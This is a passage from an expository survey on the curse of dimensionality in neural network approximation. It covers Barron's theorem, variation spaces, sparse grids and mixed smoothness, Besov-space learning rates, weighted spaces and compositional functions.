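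If $rC_f=10$, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 sigmoidal neurons in any dimension. The network then has about 1 million parameters for $d=100$ and 7.9 million for $d=784$.

### Sampling neurons at random

The proof writes $f$ as an average of neurons and then replaces the average by a random sample.

1. Let $\theta(\omega)$ be the phase of $\hat f(\omega)$, and let $p(\omega)=|\omega||\hat f(\omega)|/C_f$. This $p$ is a probability density, and
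$$f(x)-f(0)=\int\frac{C_f}{|\omega|}\big[\cos(\omega\cdot x+\theta(\omega))-\cos\theta(\omega)\big]\,p(\omega)\,d\omega .$$
So $f-f(0)$ is an average of waves.
2. Each of these waves depends on $x$ only through the single number $z=\omega\cdot x/|\omega|$, which lies between $-r$ and $r$. It equals 0 at $z=0$, and its slope is at most $C_f$. A function of one variable is a sum of small steps up and down, and here the heights of the steps add up to at most $2rC_f$. Therefore $f-f(0)$ is also an average of single steps, each of height at most $2rC_f$ and each located at some hyperplane.
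3. Draw $m$ steps $h_1,\dots,h_m$ independently from this average and set $f_m=f(0)+\frac1m\sum_jh_j$. At every $x$ the expected value of $f_m(x)$ is $f(x)$, and its variance is the variance of one step divided by $m$, which is at most $(2rC_f)^2/m$. The expected value of $\int|f-f_m|^2d\mu$ has the same bound.
4. At least one draw does as well as the expected value. A sigmoid with large enough inner weights comes as close to a step as one likes.

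Barron attributes the third step to Bernard Maurey. It works for the same reason that the error in estimating an integral by random sampling shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. The variance of a mean depends on the number and size of its terms, not on how many variables each term has.

The dimension can still enter through $r$ and $C_f$. For example, a ball containing the unit cube in 100 dimensions must have radius at least 5. Barron therefore gives a finer bound for cubes, which replaces $r|\omega|$ with half the side length times $|\omega_1|+\dots+|\omega_d|$. This bound is never larger than the one for the smallest ball containing the cube, but for many functions it still grows with $d$.

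The bound concerns mean-square error. Barron extended the rate to uniform error in 1992, and Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, reproved the extension to correct a minor inaccuracy. Both bounds show only that good neurons exist. Sampling them as the proof does requires knowing $\hat f$, and Barron wrote that no algorithm was known to find accurate networks in time polynomial in $d$.

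### A small constant and an enormous one

The Gaussian $f(x)=e^{-|x|^2/2}$ has a small constant $C_f$. Its Fourier transform is the density of a standard normal random vector, so $C_f$ is the average length of such a vector. The average squared length is $d$, so $C_f\le\sqrt d$. About $r^2d/\varepsilon^2$ neurons are therefore enough to approximate $f$ with error $\varepsilon$ on a ball of radius $r$.

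Products behave very differently. Consider

$$f(x)=\prod_{j=1}^d\sqrt e\;x_j\,e^{-x_j^2/2}.$$

Each factor stays between $-1$ and 1, and so does $f$. The Fourier transform of one factor has size $\sqrt e\,|\omega_j|$ times the normal density, and this integrates to $\sqrt{2e/\pi}\approx1.316$. The size of $\hat f$ is the product of these sizes, and $|\omega|\ge|\omega_1|$, so

$$C_f\ge\sqrt e\,\Big(\frac{2e}{\pi}\Big)^{(d-1)/2}.$$

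For $d=100$ this is about $10^{12}$. On a ball of radius 10, where $f$ reaches both 1 and $-1$, Barron's bound then guarantees an error of 0.1 only with at least $10^{28}$ neurons.

The waves in the Gaussian all peak at the origin, so their sizes add up to $f(0)=1$. In the product, the sizes add up to $1.316^d$, and the function stays below 1 only because the waves cancel almost everywhere. *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) warns that many products and many radial functions (those that depend only on $|x|$) have exponentially large constants.

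However, a large $C_f$ does not prove that networks do badly. Suppose every input coordinate is either $1$ or $-1$. On these $2^d$ points, the product above and the single wave $\cos\big(\tfrac\pi2(d-x_1-\dots-x_d)\big)$ both equal the product of the coordinates' signs. The wave's constant is only $\tfrac\pi2\sqrt d$, or about 16 for $d=100$, which lowers the bound from $10^{28}$ neurons to 2.5 million. The relevant constant is the smallest one among all functions that agree with $f$ where the data lie. Barron left open how to find it. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it remains hard to check whether a given function belongs to the spaces now in use.

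### What fixed bases cannot do

Polynomials, splines and Fourier series all combine functions chosen independently of the target. Barron proved that no such method can match the networks. For any $m$ fixed functions, the worst mean-square error over the functions on the unit cube with constant at most $C$ is at least $\kappa\,(C/d)\,m^{-1/d}$, where $\kappa>0$ is a universal number.

The proof rests on the number of different waves that have the same frequency. Take $d=100$ and the cube version of the constant, the integral of $(|\omega_1|+\dots+|\omega_d|)|\hat f(\omega)|$. For every choice of 10 coordinates, consider the wave

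$$\frac{C}{20\pi}\cos\big(2\pi(x_{i_1}+\dots+x_{i_{10}})\big).$$

There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ such waves. Each has constant $C$, and any two are orthogonal on the cube. The combinations of $m$ fixed functions form a space of dimension at most $m$, which can capture on average at most a fraction $m/(1.7\times10^{13})$ of a wave's squared size. With 8.6 trillion fixed functions, that fraction is at most one half, so for at least one wave, half the squared size remains as squared error, which makes the error $C/126$. Barron's theorem guarantees that a network with about 4,000 neurons, or 400,000 parameters, can achieve the same error for every function in the class, because the network's directions can depend on the target.

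Kernel methods need a separate argument because they can combine infinitely many fixed functions, as long as the combination has a bounded norm. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* shows that, for certain kernels, relatively few fixed functions are enough to approximate any such combination closely, so Barron's lower bound carries over. These kernels include those of random feature models, which are networks whose inner weights are drawn randomly and then frozen, and some neural tangent kernels, which describe very wide networks whose weights barely move in training. The paper proves that there is a Barron function that these methods approximate poorly at infinitely many bounds on the norm, though not necessarily at every bound.

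### Barron's estimation bound

In 1994 Barron added the cost of learning from $n$ noisy samples. His estimator minimises the squared error on the samples plus a penalty for complexity, and he assumes that the outputs lie in a known interval. For inputs in the cube $[-1,1]^d$, and up to a constant factor, the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{C_f^2}{m}+\frac{md}{n}\log n .$$

The first term is the approximation error. The second is roughly the number of parameters per sample. They balance at $m\approx C_f\sqrt{n/(d\log n)}$, where the squared error is of order

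$$C_f\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}} .$$

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the squared error for Barron functions takes 4 times as many samples in every dimension, compared with 67 million times as many for general functions with $d=100$ and $s=2$.

With $C_f=10$, $d=100$ and a hidden constant of 1, a squared error of 0.01 still takes about 2 billion samples. The bound also assumes that someone can find the minimiser.

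### Several spaces with one name

Barron's proof uses the Fourier transform only to show that $f$ is an average of neurons. Later authors assumed this directly. The variation norm of $f$ with respect to a set of neurons is the smallest $c$ for which $f/c$ is a combination $\sum_ja_jh_j$ of those neurons with $\sum_j|a_j|\le1$, or a limit of such combinations. If no neuron in the set has size above $K$, Maurey's argument gives an error of at most $cK/\sqrt m$.

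Věra Kůrková introduced this norm in the 1990s, and Francis Bach studied it for ReLU neurons in 2017. Weinan E, Chao Ma and Lei Wu defined their "Barron space" through infinitely wide networks, as the functions

$$f(x)=\mathbb E\big[a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\big]$$

for some random $a$, $w$ and $b$ with a finite average of $|a|(|w|+|b|)$. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, note that for ReLU this space and the variation space are the same, with equivalent norms. The variation norm for ReLU uses weight vectors $w$ of length 1 and offsets $b$ in a bounded interval, since otherwise the neurons could be arbitrarily large.

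The Fourier class is a different set of functions. On a bounded region, the classes compare as follows.

| Class | Contains a single step? | Contains a single ReLU neuron? | Contains every $f$ with finite $C_f$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite $C_f$ | no | no | yes |
| Variation space of steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Variation space of ReLU neurons | no | yes | no |

If $C_f$ is finite, $f$ has a continuous gradient, so it cannot have the kink of a ReLU neuron. The last "no" in the table comes from Caragea and colleagues, who showed that a Fourier condition guarantees membership in the ReLU space only if it weights $|\hat f(\omega)|$ by at least the second power of the frequency, while $C_f$ uses the first. ReLU networks still approximate every function with finite $C_f$ at the rate $m^{-1/2}$, but they use ever steeper ramps, and the ReLU variation norm counts the size of the ramps' weights.

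From here on, a Barron function is a member of the ReLU variation space.

### The sharp rate

For averages of neurons with activation $\max(0,t)^k$, the exponent $1/2$ is slightly too pessimistic. Siegel and Xu proved that shallow networks reach a mean-square error of order

$$m^{-\frac12-\frac{2k+1}{2d}}$$

over the unit ball of the variation space, and that no larger exponent is possible for networks with bounded outer weights. The case $k=0$ means steps and $k=1$ means ReLU.

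The improvement comes from sampling more evenly. A neuron has $d$ free parameters, $d-1$ for its direction and one for its offset. One can sort the neurons into about $m$ groups with similar parameters, each of width of order $m^{-1/d}$, and draw from every group. Only differences within a group then contribute to the error. Two step functions whose parameters differ by $\delta$ disagree on a region of volume about $\delta$, so their mean-square distance is about $\sqrt\delta$. The error is therefore multiplied by a further factor $m^{-1/(2d)}$, as Makovoz found in 1996. Two ReLU neurons whose parameters differ by $\delta$ are only about $\delta$ apart, which gives a factor $m^{-1/d}$. Siegel and Xu improve this further by using how smoothly a neuron depends on its parameters. It has $k+\tfrac12$ derivatives with respect to them in the mean-square sense, which gives the full factor $m^{-(2k+1)/(2d)}$.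 Earlier work had reached the same exponent for ReLU using geometric discrepancy theory.

The gain is small in high dimension. With ReLU, $d=100$ and a million neurons, the extra factor is 0.81. The constant in front of the rate may also depend on $d$ in a way that is not specified in the theorem.

Siegel and Xu also showed that, for the same functions, the best choice of $m$ fixed basis functions has a worst-case error of order $m^{-(2k+1)/(2d)}$, without the extra $1/2$ in the exponent that networks achieve. For ReLU and $d=100$, this is $m^{-0.015}$.

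### How small the class becomes

The main objection to these theorems is that the unit ball of Barron functions shrinks as $d$ grows. As the comparison in bits showed, its metric entropy falls at the same rate as that of a Sobolev ball of functions with $(d+3)/2$ square-integrable derivatives, or 51.5 derivatives for 100 inputs. Mao and Xu therefore attribute the good rate to the small size of the class.

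The class is also small compared with the Lipschitz functions, as an argument from *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* shows. If we draw $n$ random points in the unit cube, then simultaneously for all Barron functions of norm at most $V$, the average over the points differs from the integral over the cube by at most about $V/\sqrt n$, up to a factor polynomial in $d$. The Lipschitz fooling function used earlier, the distance to the nearest of the $n$ points, is zero at all of them, but for $n=2^d$ its integral is at least $1/16$. Any function that stays within $1/64$ of it has an average of at most $1/64$ over the points and an integral of at least $3/64$. A Barron function this close must therefore have norm at least about $2^{d/2}/32$. For $d=100$ this is $3.5\times10^{13}$, so requiring the norm to be at most 1 is very restrictive in high dimension.

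But classes with equal entropy can contain different kinds of functions. The ReLU ball contains single neurons, which have only $3/2$ derivatives. Lerma-Pineda, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension-independent learning rates for high-dimensional classification problems*, describe the same space using integrals over hyperplanes. This description explains both the equal entropy and the presence of single neurons. They integrate $f$ over every hyperplane, differentiate the result $d+1$ times as the hyperplane moves along its normal direction, and add up the absolute size of that derivative. Integrating over hyperplanes adds $(d-1)/2$ derivatives, so the procedure takes a net $(d+1)-(d-1)/2=(d+3)/2$ derivatives of $f$, the same number as in the entropy comparison. But the total may be concentrated in spikes, and for a single ReLU neuron it consists of one spike, at the neuron's own hyperplane.

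Fixed bases cannot exploit this kind of simplicity. The table gives the exponent of $1/m$ in the error for $d=100$, where $m$ is the number of basis functions or neurons.

| Class | Best fixed basis | Shallow ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Sobolev ball with 51.5 derivatives | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Unit ball of Barron functions | 0.015 | 0.515 |

Mao and Xu's explanation fits the first row. The class in the second row has the same entropy, but every fixed basis converges far more slowly than the networks, so the adaptable neurons matter there.

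### Counting derivatives differently

Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, argues that the curse returns if one measures smoothness in a way that suits networks. Schavemaker splits $f$ into angular patterns on spheres around the origin, applies a different operator to the radial profile of each pattern, and recombines the results. At high frequencies each operator behaves like a derivative of order $(d+1)/2$. Schavemaker proves that every function with integrable $\hat f$ and finite $C_f$ has norm at most $C_f$ in the resulting space. By this measure, a Barron function in the Fourier sense has about $d/2$ derivatives. The rate $m^{-1/2}$ is then the classical rate $m^{-s/d}$ with smoothness $s \approx d/2$.

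The evidence for this reading is tentative. The theorem shows that one space contains another, but this does not imply that functions with a fixed number of the new derivatives have an error of order $m^{-\text{smoothness}/d}$. That would also have to be proved before the new smoothness could take the place of the classical one. Schavemaker presents the work mainly as motivation for the idea that classical smoothness may be the wrong measure for shallow networks, and agrees that Barron functions escape the curse when smoothness is measured classically.

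The argument also does not change the number of neurons needed. If $rC_f$ grows at most polynomially in $d$, then $m=(rC_f/\varepsilon)^2$ neurons suffice, and approximation is tractable in the number of parameters. Schavemaker's result and the entropy comparison both suggest that a bounded norm becomes a stronger assumption with every added variable.

### Classifiers with Barron boundaries

A classifier jumps from one label to another, so it is neither Lipschitz nor a Barron function. Caragea and colleagues instead make their assumption about the boundary between the classes. In the simplest case, the classifier is 1 where $x_1\le g(x_2,\dots,x_d)$ and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ satisfies Barron's Fourier condition.

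The network first approximates $g$ uniformly to within some $\delta$, then applies a steep ReLU ramp to the difference between $x_1$ and this approximation. The output can be wrong only in a strip of width about $2\delta$ around the boundary. If the data distribution puts a probability of order $\delta$ on such strips, as the uniform distribution does, then approximating $g$ with $m$ neurons leads to misclassifying a fraction of order $m^{-1/2}$ of the inputs. For boundaries that have this form only locally, further neurons join the pieces. The complete network has three hidden layers and of order $d+m$ neurons, and its error is at most of order $d^{3/2}m^{-1/2}$.

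They also proved that for the uniform distribution, networks with suitably limited weights cannot improve the exponent beyond $1/2+1/(d-1)$, where size now means the number of parameters. They show that no useful rate holds without the condition on the data distribution. The network with the fewest training errors on $n$ correctly labeled samples misclassifies a fraction of order $n^{-1/4}$ of inputs, up to logarithms and a power of $d$.

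Lerma-Pineda and colleagues assume instead that $g$ belongs to the ReLU variation space. Two hidden layers then suffice, and for uniform data the error falls as $m^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$. The error after training on $n$ samples falls almost as fast as $n^{-(d+3)/(3d+3)}$, or about $n^{-0.34}$ for $d=100$. Unlike Caragea and colleagues, they leave open how the constants depend on $d$. In their experiments on artificial classification problems, networks learned boundaries with a bounded Barron or variation norm better than boundaries where only the maximum or average size of $g$ was bounded.

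## Mixed smoothness, and dimension hidden in logarithms and constants

For Barron functions, the exponent of the approximation rate is above 1/2 in every dimension. An older assumption, that mixed derivatives are bounded, gives an even better exponent for both ordinary grids and networks. But the dimension still appears in the power of a logarithmic factor and in constants that many theorems leave unspecified. For realistic numbers of inputs, these factors can matter more than the exponent.

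### Sparse grids

Ordinary smoothness of order 2 bounds the derivatives whose orders add up to at most 2. Mixed smoothness of order 2 bounds every derivative that differentiates at most twice in each variable. In two variables this adds

$$\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_1^2\partial x_2},\qquad \frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_1\partial x_2^2},\qquad \frac{\partial^4 f}{\partial x_1^2\partial x_2^2},$$

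and in $d$ variables the highest derivative has order $2d$. The total smoothness therefore grows with the number of variables, as it did for Barron functions. Sums and products of smooth functions of one variable meet the condition. The functions that meet it and vanish on the boundary of the unit cube form a Korobov space, named after N. M. Korobov, who wrote about such functions in 1959. The boundary condition only simplifies the formulas.

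To see how the extra derivatives help, we first build a function $f$ of one variable from hat functions, which are triangles of height 1. Level 1 has one hat centred at 1/2, level 2 has hats centred at 1/4 and 3/4, and level $l$ has $2^{l-1}$ hats of half-width $2^{-l}$. Each hat's coefficient is the value of $f$ at its centre minus the average of $f$ at its two ends. If $|f''|\le1$, the coefficient is at most $\tfrac12\cdot4^{-l}$ in absolute value.

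In $d$ variables, each building block is a product of $d$ hats, one for each variable. We group these products by their levels $l_1,\dots,l_d$ and let $L=l_1+\dots+l_d$. Each group contains $2^{L-d}$ products. If the highest mixed derivative is at most 1 in size, each coefficient is at most $2^{-d}4^{-L}$ in size.

Both numbers depend only on $L$. In two variables, the groups with levels $(5,5)$ and $(9,1)$ each contain 256 products, with coefficients of at most $2^{-22}$. A full grid with $n$ levels includes every group whose levels are all at most $n$, so most of its points are in groups with large $L$ and tiny coefficients. A sparse grid, which goes back to Smolyak in 1963, keeps only the groups with $L\le n+d-1$. With five levels in ten variables, the full grid has $31^{10}$ points, or $8.2\times10^{14}$, and the sparse grid has 13,441.

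On the Korobov space, the uniform error of a sparse grid with $N$ points is of order $N^{-2}(\log N)^{3(d-1)}$, compared with $N^{-2/d}$ for a full grid.

### A network that copies a sparse grid

Montanelli and Du (2017), in *New error bounds for deep ReLU networks using sparse grids*, turned this grid into a deep ReLU network. A hat with centre $c$ and half-width $h$ takes three neurons:

$$\sigma\Big(1-\sigma\big(\tfrac{x-c}{h}\big)-\sigma\big(\tfrac{c-x}{h}\big)\Big).$$

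Multiplying the hats is harder, because ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions. Yarotsky's solution starts from the tent function $g$, which rises from 0 to 1 on $[0,\frac12]$ and falls back to 0 on $[\frac12,1]$. Applying $g$ to its own output $k$ times gives a sawtooth $g_k$ with $2^{k-1}$ teeth, at a cost proportional to $k$. The sum $t-\sum_{k\le m}g_k(t)/4^k$ then differs from $t^2$ by at most $4^{-(m+1)}$, and products follow from $xy=\frac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big)$. Montanelli and Du arrange $d-1$ such multiplications in a binary tree for each grid point, and the output layer adds up the results with the grid's coefficients. For error $\varepsilon$ the network has a depth of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)\log d$ and a size of order

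$$\varepsilon^{-1/2}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{\frac32(d-1)+1}\,\log d .$$

Only the output coefficients depend on the target, so the network is a combination of fixed functions and cannot approximate the target better than the sparse grid it copies. *Deep ReLU neural networks in high-dimensional approximation* (2020) gives a similar explicit construction and lower bounds on the network size. *Some Super-approximation Rates of ReLU Neural Networks for Korobov Functions* (2025) extends the faster rates of very deep networks to this class.

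Mixed smoothness also depends on the choice of axes, which Montanelli and Du list as a limitation. The function $\max(0,x_1-\frac12)$ has bounded mixed derivatives of order 1. Rotating its kink by 45 degrees gives $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$, whose derivative $\partial^2f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ is infinite along the kink. A single ReLU neuron represents either function exactly.

### The rate for ten variables

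For $d=10$ the sparse-grid rate is $N^{-2}(\log N)^{27}$. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, it rises to about $6\times10^{18}$ at $N\approx730{,}000$ and falls below 1 only at $N\approx2.3\times10^{23}$. The full-grid rate $N^{-1/5}$, also with a constant of 1, is smaller until $N\approx7\times10^{26}$.

A constant of 1 is an arbitrary choice, though, and here it is a very bad one. If $f$ vanishes on the boundary and its highest mixed derivative is at most 1, then $|f|\le8^{-d}$, with equality for the product of the factors $x_j(1-x_j)/2$ at the centre of the cube. For $d=10$, returning zero for every function already gives an error below $10^{-9}$. It makes more sense to measure the error as a fraction of $8^{-10}$. Adding up the bounds on all the coefficients that a grid leaves out gives these guarantees:

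| Grid in ten variables | Points | Guaranteed error as a fraction of $8^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 5 levels | 13,441 | 4.6 |
| Sparse, 8 levels | 1.9 million | 0.71 |
| Sparse, 11 levels | 128 million | 0.07 |
| Full, 6 levels | $9.8\times10^{17}$ | 0.04 |

So the grid with 13,441 points has an error guarantee worse than returning zero, but 128 million points are enough for a useful guarantee, far fewer than $10^{23}$. For very large $N$, the constant in front of $N^{-2}(\log_2N)^{27}$ is about $3\times10^{-17}$ in these units. The number of points needed still climbs steeply with dimension. By the same calculation, bringing the error below a tenth of $8^{-d}$ takes about $10^{17}$ points for $d=20$.

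### Learning from samples

*Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (Suzuki, 2018) studies how well deep ReLU networks learn such functions from $n$ noisy samples. It uses Besov spaces, which measure smoothness by differences instead of derivatives. The measure averages, over the cube, the $p$-th power of the difference between values of $f$ at points up to a distance $t$ apart (for higher orders, it uses differences of differences). The function has smoothness $s$ if the $p$-th root of this average shrinks like $t^s$. A second index, $q$, makes finer distinctions. When $p$ is small, large differences on small regions count for little, so the function may have spikes and jumps. The mixed version takes differences in several coordinates at once, with steps $t_1,t_2,\dots$, and requires the result to shrink like $t_1^s\,t_2^s\cdots$ for every group of coordinates.

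For a mixed Besov space, Suzuki bounds the expected squared error by a multiple of

$$n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+1}}\,(\log n)^{\frac{2(d-1)(s+u)}{2s+1}+2},$$

where $u\ge0$ depends on $p$ and $q$. The power of $n$ is the one for functions of a single variable. The power of the logarithm grows with $d$, and for some choices of $p$ and $q$ Suzuki's lower bound for all methods contains the same power, apart from the final 2. With $s=2$, $u=0$ and a constant of 1, the bound falls below 1 at about $7\times10^{18}$ samples for $d=10$ and at about $10^{286}$ for $d=100$. As with the grids, the true constant could change these figures enormously, and the lower bound does not help, because it treats $d$ as fixed.

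Suzuki gives a second bound, which moves the dimension $d$ from the logarithm into the constant. For $u=0$, the bound is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+1+\log_2e)}(\log n)^2$, or about $n^{-0.62}(\log n)^2$ for $s=2$. At resolution level $K$, the number of basis functions is about $2^K$ times at most $e^{K}e^{d-1}$. The factor $e^K$ worsens the exponent, and the factor $e^{d-1}$, about $10^{43}$ for $d=100$, multiplies the number of samples needed.

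Both bounds assume that someone can compute the best-fitting sparse network, which is why Suzuki calls them "ideal". The networks do have an advantage of their own on spiky functions, even in one variable. For a class of single-variable functions that may have jumps ($s=p=q=1$), they reach a squared error of order $n^{-2/3}$ up to logarithms, while kernel methods and all other estimators that depend linearly on the outputs $y_i$ cannot beat $n^{-1/2}$.

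Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, object that mixed smoothness is a strong demand in every direction and that its logarithmic factor is too large to neglect. They use anisotropic Besov spaces instead, in which $f$ has its own smoothness $\beta_j$ in each direction $j$. The estimation rate, up to logarithms, is

$$n^{-\frac{2\tilde\beta}{2\tilde\beta+1}},\qquad \tilde\beta=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^d\frac1{\beta_j}\Big)^{-1}.$$

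If every $\beta_j$ equals $s$, then $\tilde\beta=s/d$ and the formula reduces to the classical rate $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. The exponent stays away from zero as $d$ grows only if the sum of the $1/\beta_j$ stays bounded, so $f$ must be smoother and smoother in later directions. With $\beta_j=2j^2$, for example, the exponent is at least 0.70 in every dimension. The result also covers functions of the form $h(Ax+b)$ with an unknown matrix $A$, so the directions need not be the coordinate axes. Suzuki and Nitanda also show that linear estimators depend more heavily on the dimension than networks do.

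### Fast rates with exponential cost

The clearest case of a curse that a rate does not reveal is Novak and Woźniakowski's lower bound of $2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ samples for infinitely smooth functions with every derivative at most 1 in size. The proof, which Krieg and Ullrich sketch, pairs up the variables and considers all sums of the form

$$\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}^m}a_i\,(x_1+x_2)^{i_1}(x_3+x_4)^{i_2}\cdots(x_{2m-1}+x_{2m})^{i_m},\qquad m=\lfloor d/2\rfloor .$$

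Each sum of a pair, such as $x_1+x_2$, ranges over an interval of length 2, so differentiating never increases the size of these functions. The same is true of the polynomials that Geuchen and Voigtlaender used on $[-1,1]^d$. The functions form a space of dimension $2^m$. With fewer than $2^m$ samples, some function of size 1 in the space is zero at every sample point, and the proof ends like the bump argument.

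These functions belong to every class defined by bounding all mixed derivatives up to some order by 1, so uniform approximation on such a class also suffers from the curse. Smolyak's method still gives an error of order $n^{-\alpha}$ for every $\alpha$ below the order of mixed smoothness. For mean-square error, with derivatives also measured in mean square, Krieg and Ullrich cite Weimar's lower bound of $2^{\lfloor d/24\rfloor}$ samples, which is 16 for $d=100$ and about $2\times10^{12}$ for $d=1000$.

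A constant factor in an error bound can also be small while the number of neurons it implies grows exponentially with dimension. Geuchen and Voigtlaender study shallow networks with $d/2$ complex inputs, equivalent to $d$ real ones. For functions with $s$ derivatives of size at most 1, they bound the worst-case error with $m$ neurons by $(cm)^{-s/d}$, and prove that $c$ cannot exceed $16\cdot2^{-d/2}$. For $d=100$ and $s=2$, the factor in front of $m^{-s/d}$ is therefore at least about 1.9. But the bound guarantees an error of $\varepsilon$ only with $c^{-1}\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ neurons, and $c^{-1}$ is at least $7\times10^{13}$.

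Recent work gives an exact growth rate for integration, which is easier than approximation. Sengelen Sevim has proved that integrating the infinitely smooth functions above suffers from the curse, a question Krieg and Ullrich had listed as open. Novak and Sengelen Sevim (2026), in *Optimal Quadrature and the Curse of Dimensionality for a Veronese Class*, found the best possible method for a smaller class, made of products in which each variable contributes a factor of $1$, $\cos(x_j-\frac12)$ or $\sin(x_j-\frac12)$. They allow the method to evaluate the function outside the cube.

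The best method uses points whose coordinates are each $\frac12$ or $\frac12+\pi$. A point with $k$ coordinates of the second kind has weight $q^{d-k}p^k$, where $q\approx0.979$ and $p\approx0.021$. All $2^d$ points together give the exact integral. With only $n$ evaluations, the best choice is to keep the $n$ points with the largest weights, and the error is the sum of the weights left out. Each weight is also the probability of one sequence of $d$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The number of sequences needed to cover a fixed share of the probability grows like $e^{dH}$, where $H=-p\ln p-q\ln q$ is the entropy of the coin. The number of evaluations needed for a fixed error therefore has a growth factor of $1.10546546$ per variable.

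| $d$ | $1.10546546^d$ | Evaluations needed for error 1/2 | Random samples for root-mean-square error 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22,600 | 2,135 | 4 |
| 1000 | $3.5\times10^{43}$ | $3.2\times10^{41}$ | 4 |

The middle columns differ because the growth factor omits terms that grow more slowly than exponentially. The counts in the third column are also lower bounds for the full class of infinitely smooth functions with evaluations inside the cube. The last column follows from the $1/\sqrt n$ error of random sampling, so this curse affects only deterministic methods.

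### Slow rates without the curse

An exponent such as $\alpha/d$ does not prove the curse either. Consider functions on the unit cube with Lipschitz constant $1/d$ in the maximum norm. Rescaling the count for Lipschitz constant 1 shows that an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $(1/2d\varepsilon)^d$ samples, or one sample if this number is below 1. For fixed $d$, the error after $n$ samples falls as $n^{-1/d}$, as it does for Lipschitz constant 1. But one sample is enough once $d\ge1/(2\varepsilon)$, so the number of samples does not grow exponentially with $d$ at any fixed error. The problem is still not tractable, because at $d\approx1/(2e\varepsilon)$ the number needed is about $e^{1/(2e\varepsilon)}$, which no polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ can bound.

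Large powers of logarithms can mislead in the same way. The star discrepancy of $N$ points in the unit cube measures how evenly they fill it. It is the largest difference, over all boxes with a corner at the origin, between the volume of the box and the fraction of points inside it. Classical constructions have a star discrepancy of order $(\log N)^{d-1}/N$, an expression that for $d=100$ grows until $N\approx10^{43}$. Yet Heinrich, Novak, Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski proved that $Cd/\varepsilon^2$ points suffice for a discrepancy of $\varepsilon$, with the same $C$ in every dimension. The number of points needed depends strongly on the error measure. *The curse of dimensionality for geometric L1-discrepancies with nonnegative weights* (Dick and Sengelen Sevim, 2026) shows that if one averages the difference over all boxes and asks for a fixed fraction of its starting value of $2^{-d}$, this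 number grows at least like $1.077^d$.

### Weighted spaces

One way to restore tractability is to assume that some variables matter less than others. Give each variable a weight $\gamma_j>0$ and consider the functions with

$$\sum_{u\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}}\;\prod_{j\in u}\frac1{\gamma_j}\int\Big|\frac{\partial^{|u|}f}{\partial x_u}(x_u,0)\Big|^2dx_u\;\le\;1 .$$

The sum runs over all groups $u$ of variables. Each term uses the derivative of $f$ taken once in every variable of the group, with the other variables set to 0. If all the weights equal 1, this is an ordinary class of mixed smoothness of order 1. A small $\gamma_j$ limits how much $f$ can vary with $x_j$. For example, a function of $x_j$ alone can have a root-mean-square slope of at most $\sqrt{\gamma_j}$.

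A general bound in Krieg and Ullrich's survey shows the effect. From $4n$ well-chosen samples one can recover every function in the class with a mean-square error of at most $9\sqrt{W_d/n}$, where for this class

$$W_d=\prod_{j=1}^d\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_j}2\Big)\le\exp\Big(\frac12\sum_{j=1}^d\gamma_j\Big).$$

If the weights have a finite sum, the number of samples needed for a given error has a bound that does not depend on $d$. With $\gamma_j=1/j^2$, $W_d$ stays below 2.06, and about 66,500 samples guarantee an error of 0.1 whether there are a hundred variables or a million. If all weights equal 1 instead, $W_d=1.5^d$, and the same bound is $10^{22}$ samples for $d=100$.

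Nuyens (2026) proves in *A gentle introduction to approximating high-dimensional integrals with lattice rules* that deterministic methods suffer the curse in unweighted spaces of mixed smoothness, even for integration. Randomised methods can avoid it, at least for mixed smoothness of order 1. Krieg and Ullrich report that, without weights, one such method can recover the whole function to a mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ from on the order of $d^{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ exact samples. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is about $d^{2.3}$, but the exponent rises as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

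Decaying weights suit problems whose variables have a natural order of importance. With $\gamma_j=1/j^2$, a function of the hundredth variable alone can have a root-mean-square slope of at most 0.01. There is no obvious reason for an image classifier to depend so much less on its hundredth pixel than on its first.

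## Functions built from low-dimensional parts

A compositional function is built from parts that each take few inputs and pass their results to other parts. An image classifier, for example, may depend on every pixel but combine only a few numbers at each step. The network size needed to approximate such a function can depend on the number of inputs to each part instead of on the total number of inputs, $d$. All the variables may matter equally, and the number of derivatives each part needs doesn't grow with $d$.

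### A tree with eight inputs

The standard example is

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_8)=h_7\Big(h_5\big(h_1(x_1,x_2),h_2(x_3,x_4)\big),\;h_6\big(h_3(x_5,x_6),h_4(x_7,x_8)\big)\Big).$$

The seven parts are functions of two variables, arranged in a binary tree with three levels, like the matches of a knockout tournament. When the number of inputs $d$ is a power of 2, such a tree has $d-1$ parts in $\log_2 d$ levels.

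In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues showed that deep networks can approximate these functions with few neurons. They assume that each part has $s$ continuous derivatives, that the sizes of the part and of all these derivatives add up to at most 1, and that the activation function is infinitely differentiable and not a polynomial. Their network has the same tree structure as the function, with a group of $M$ neurons in place of each part. Each group receives only two numbers, so the classical rate for two variables applies, and the group can match its part to within an error $\delta$ of order $M^{-s/2}$.

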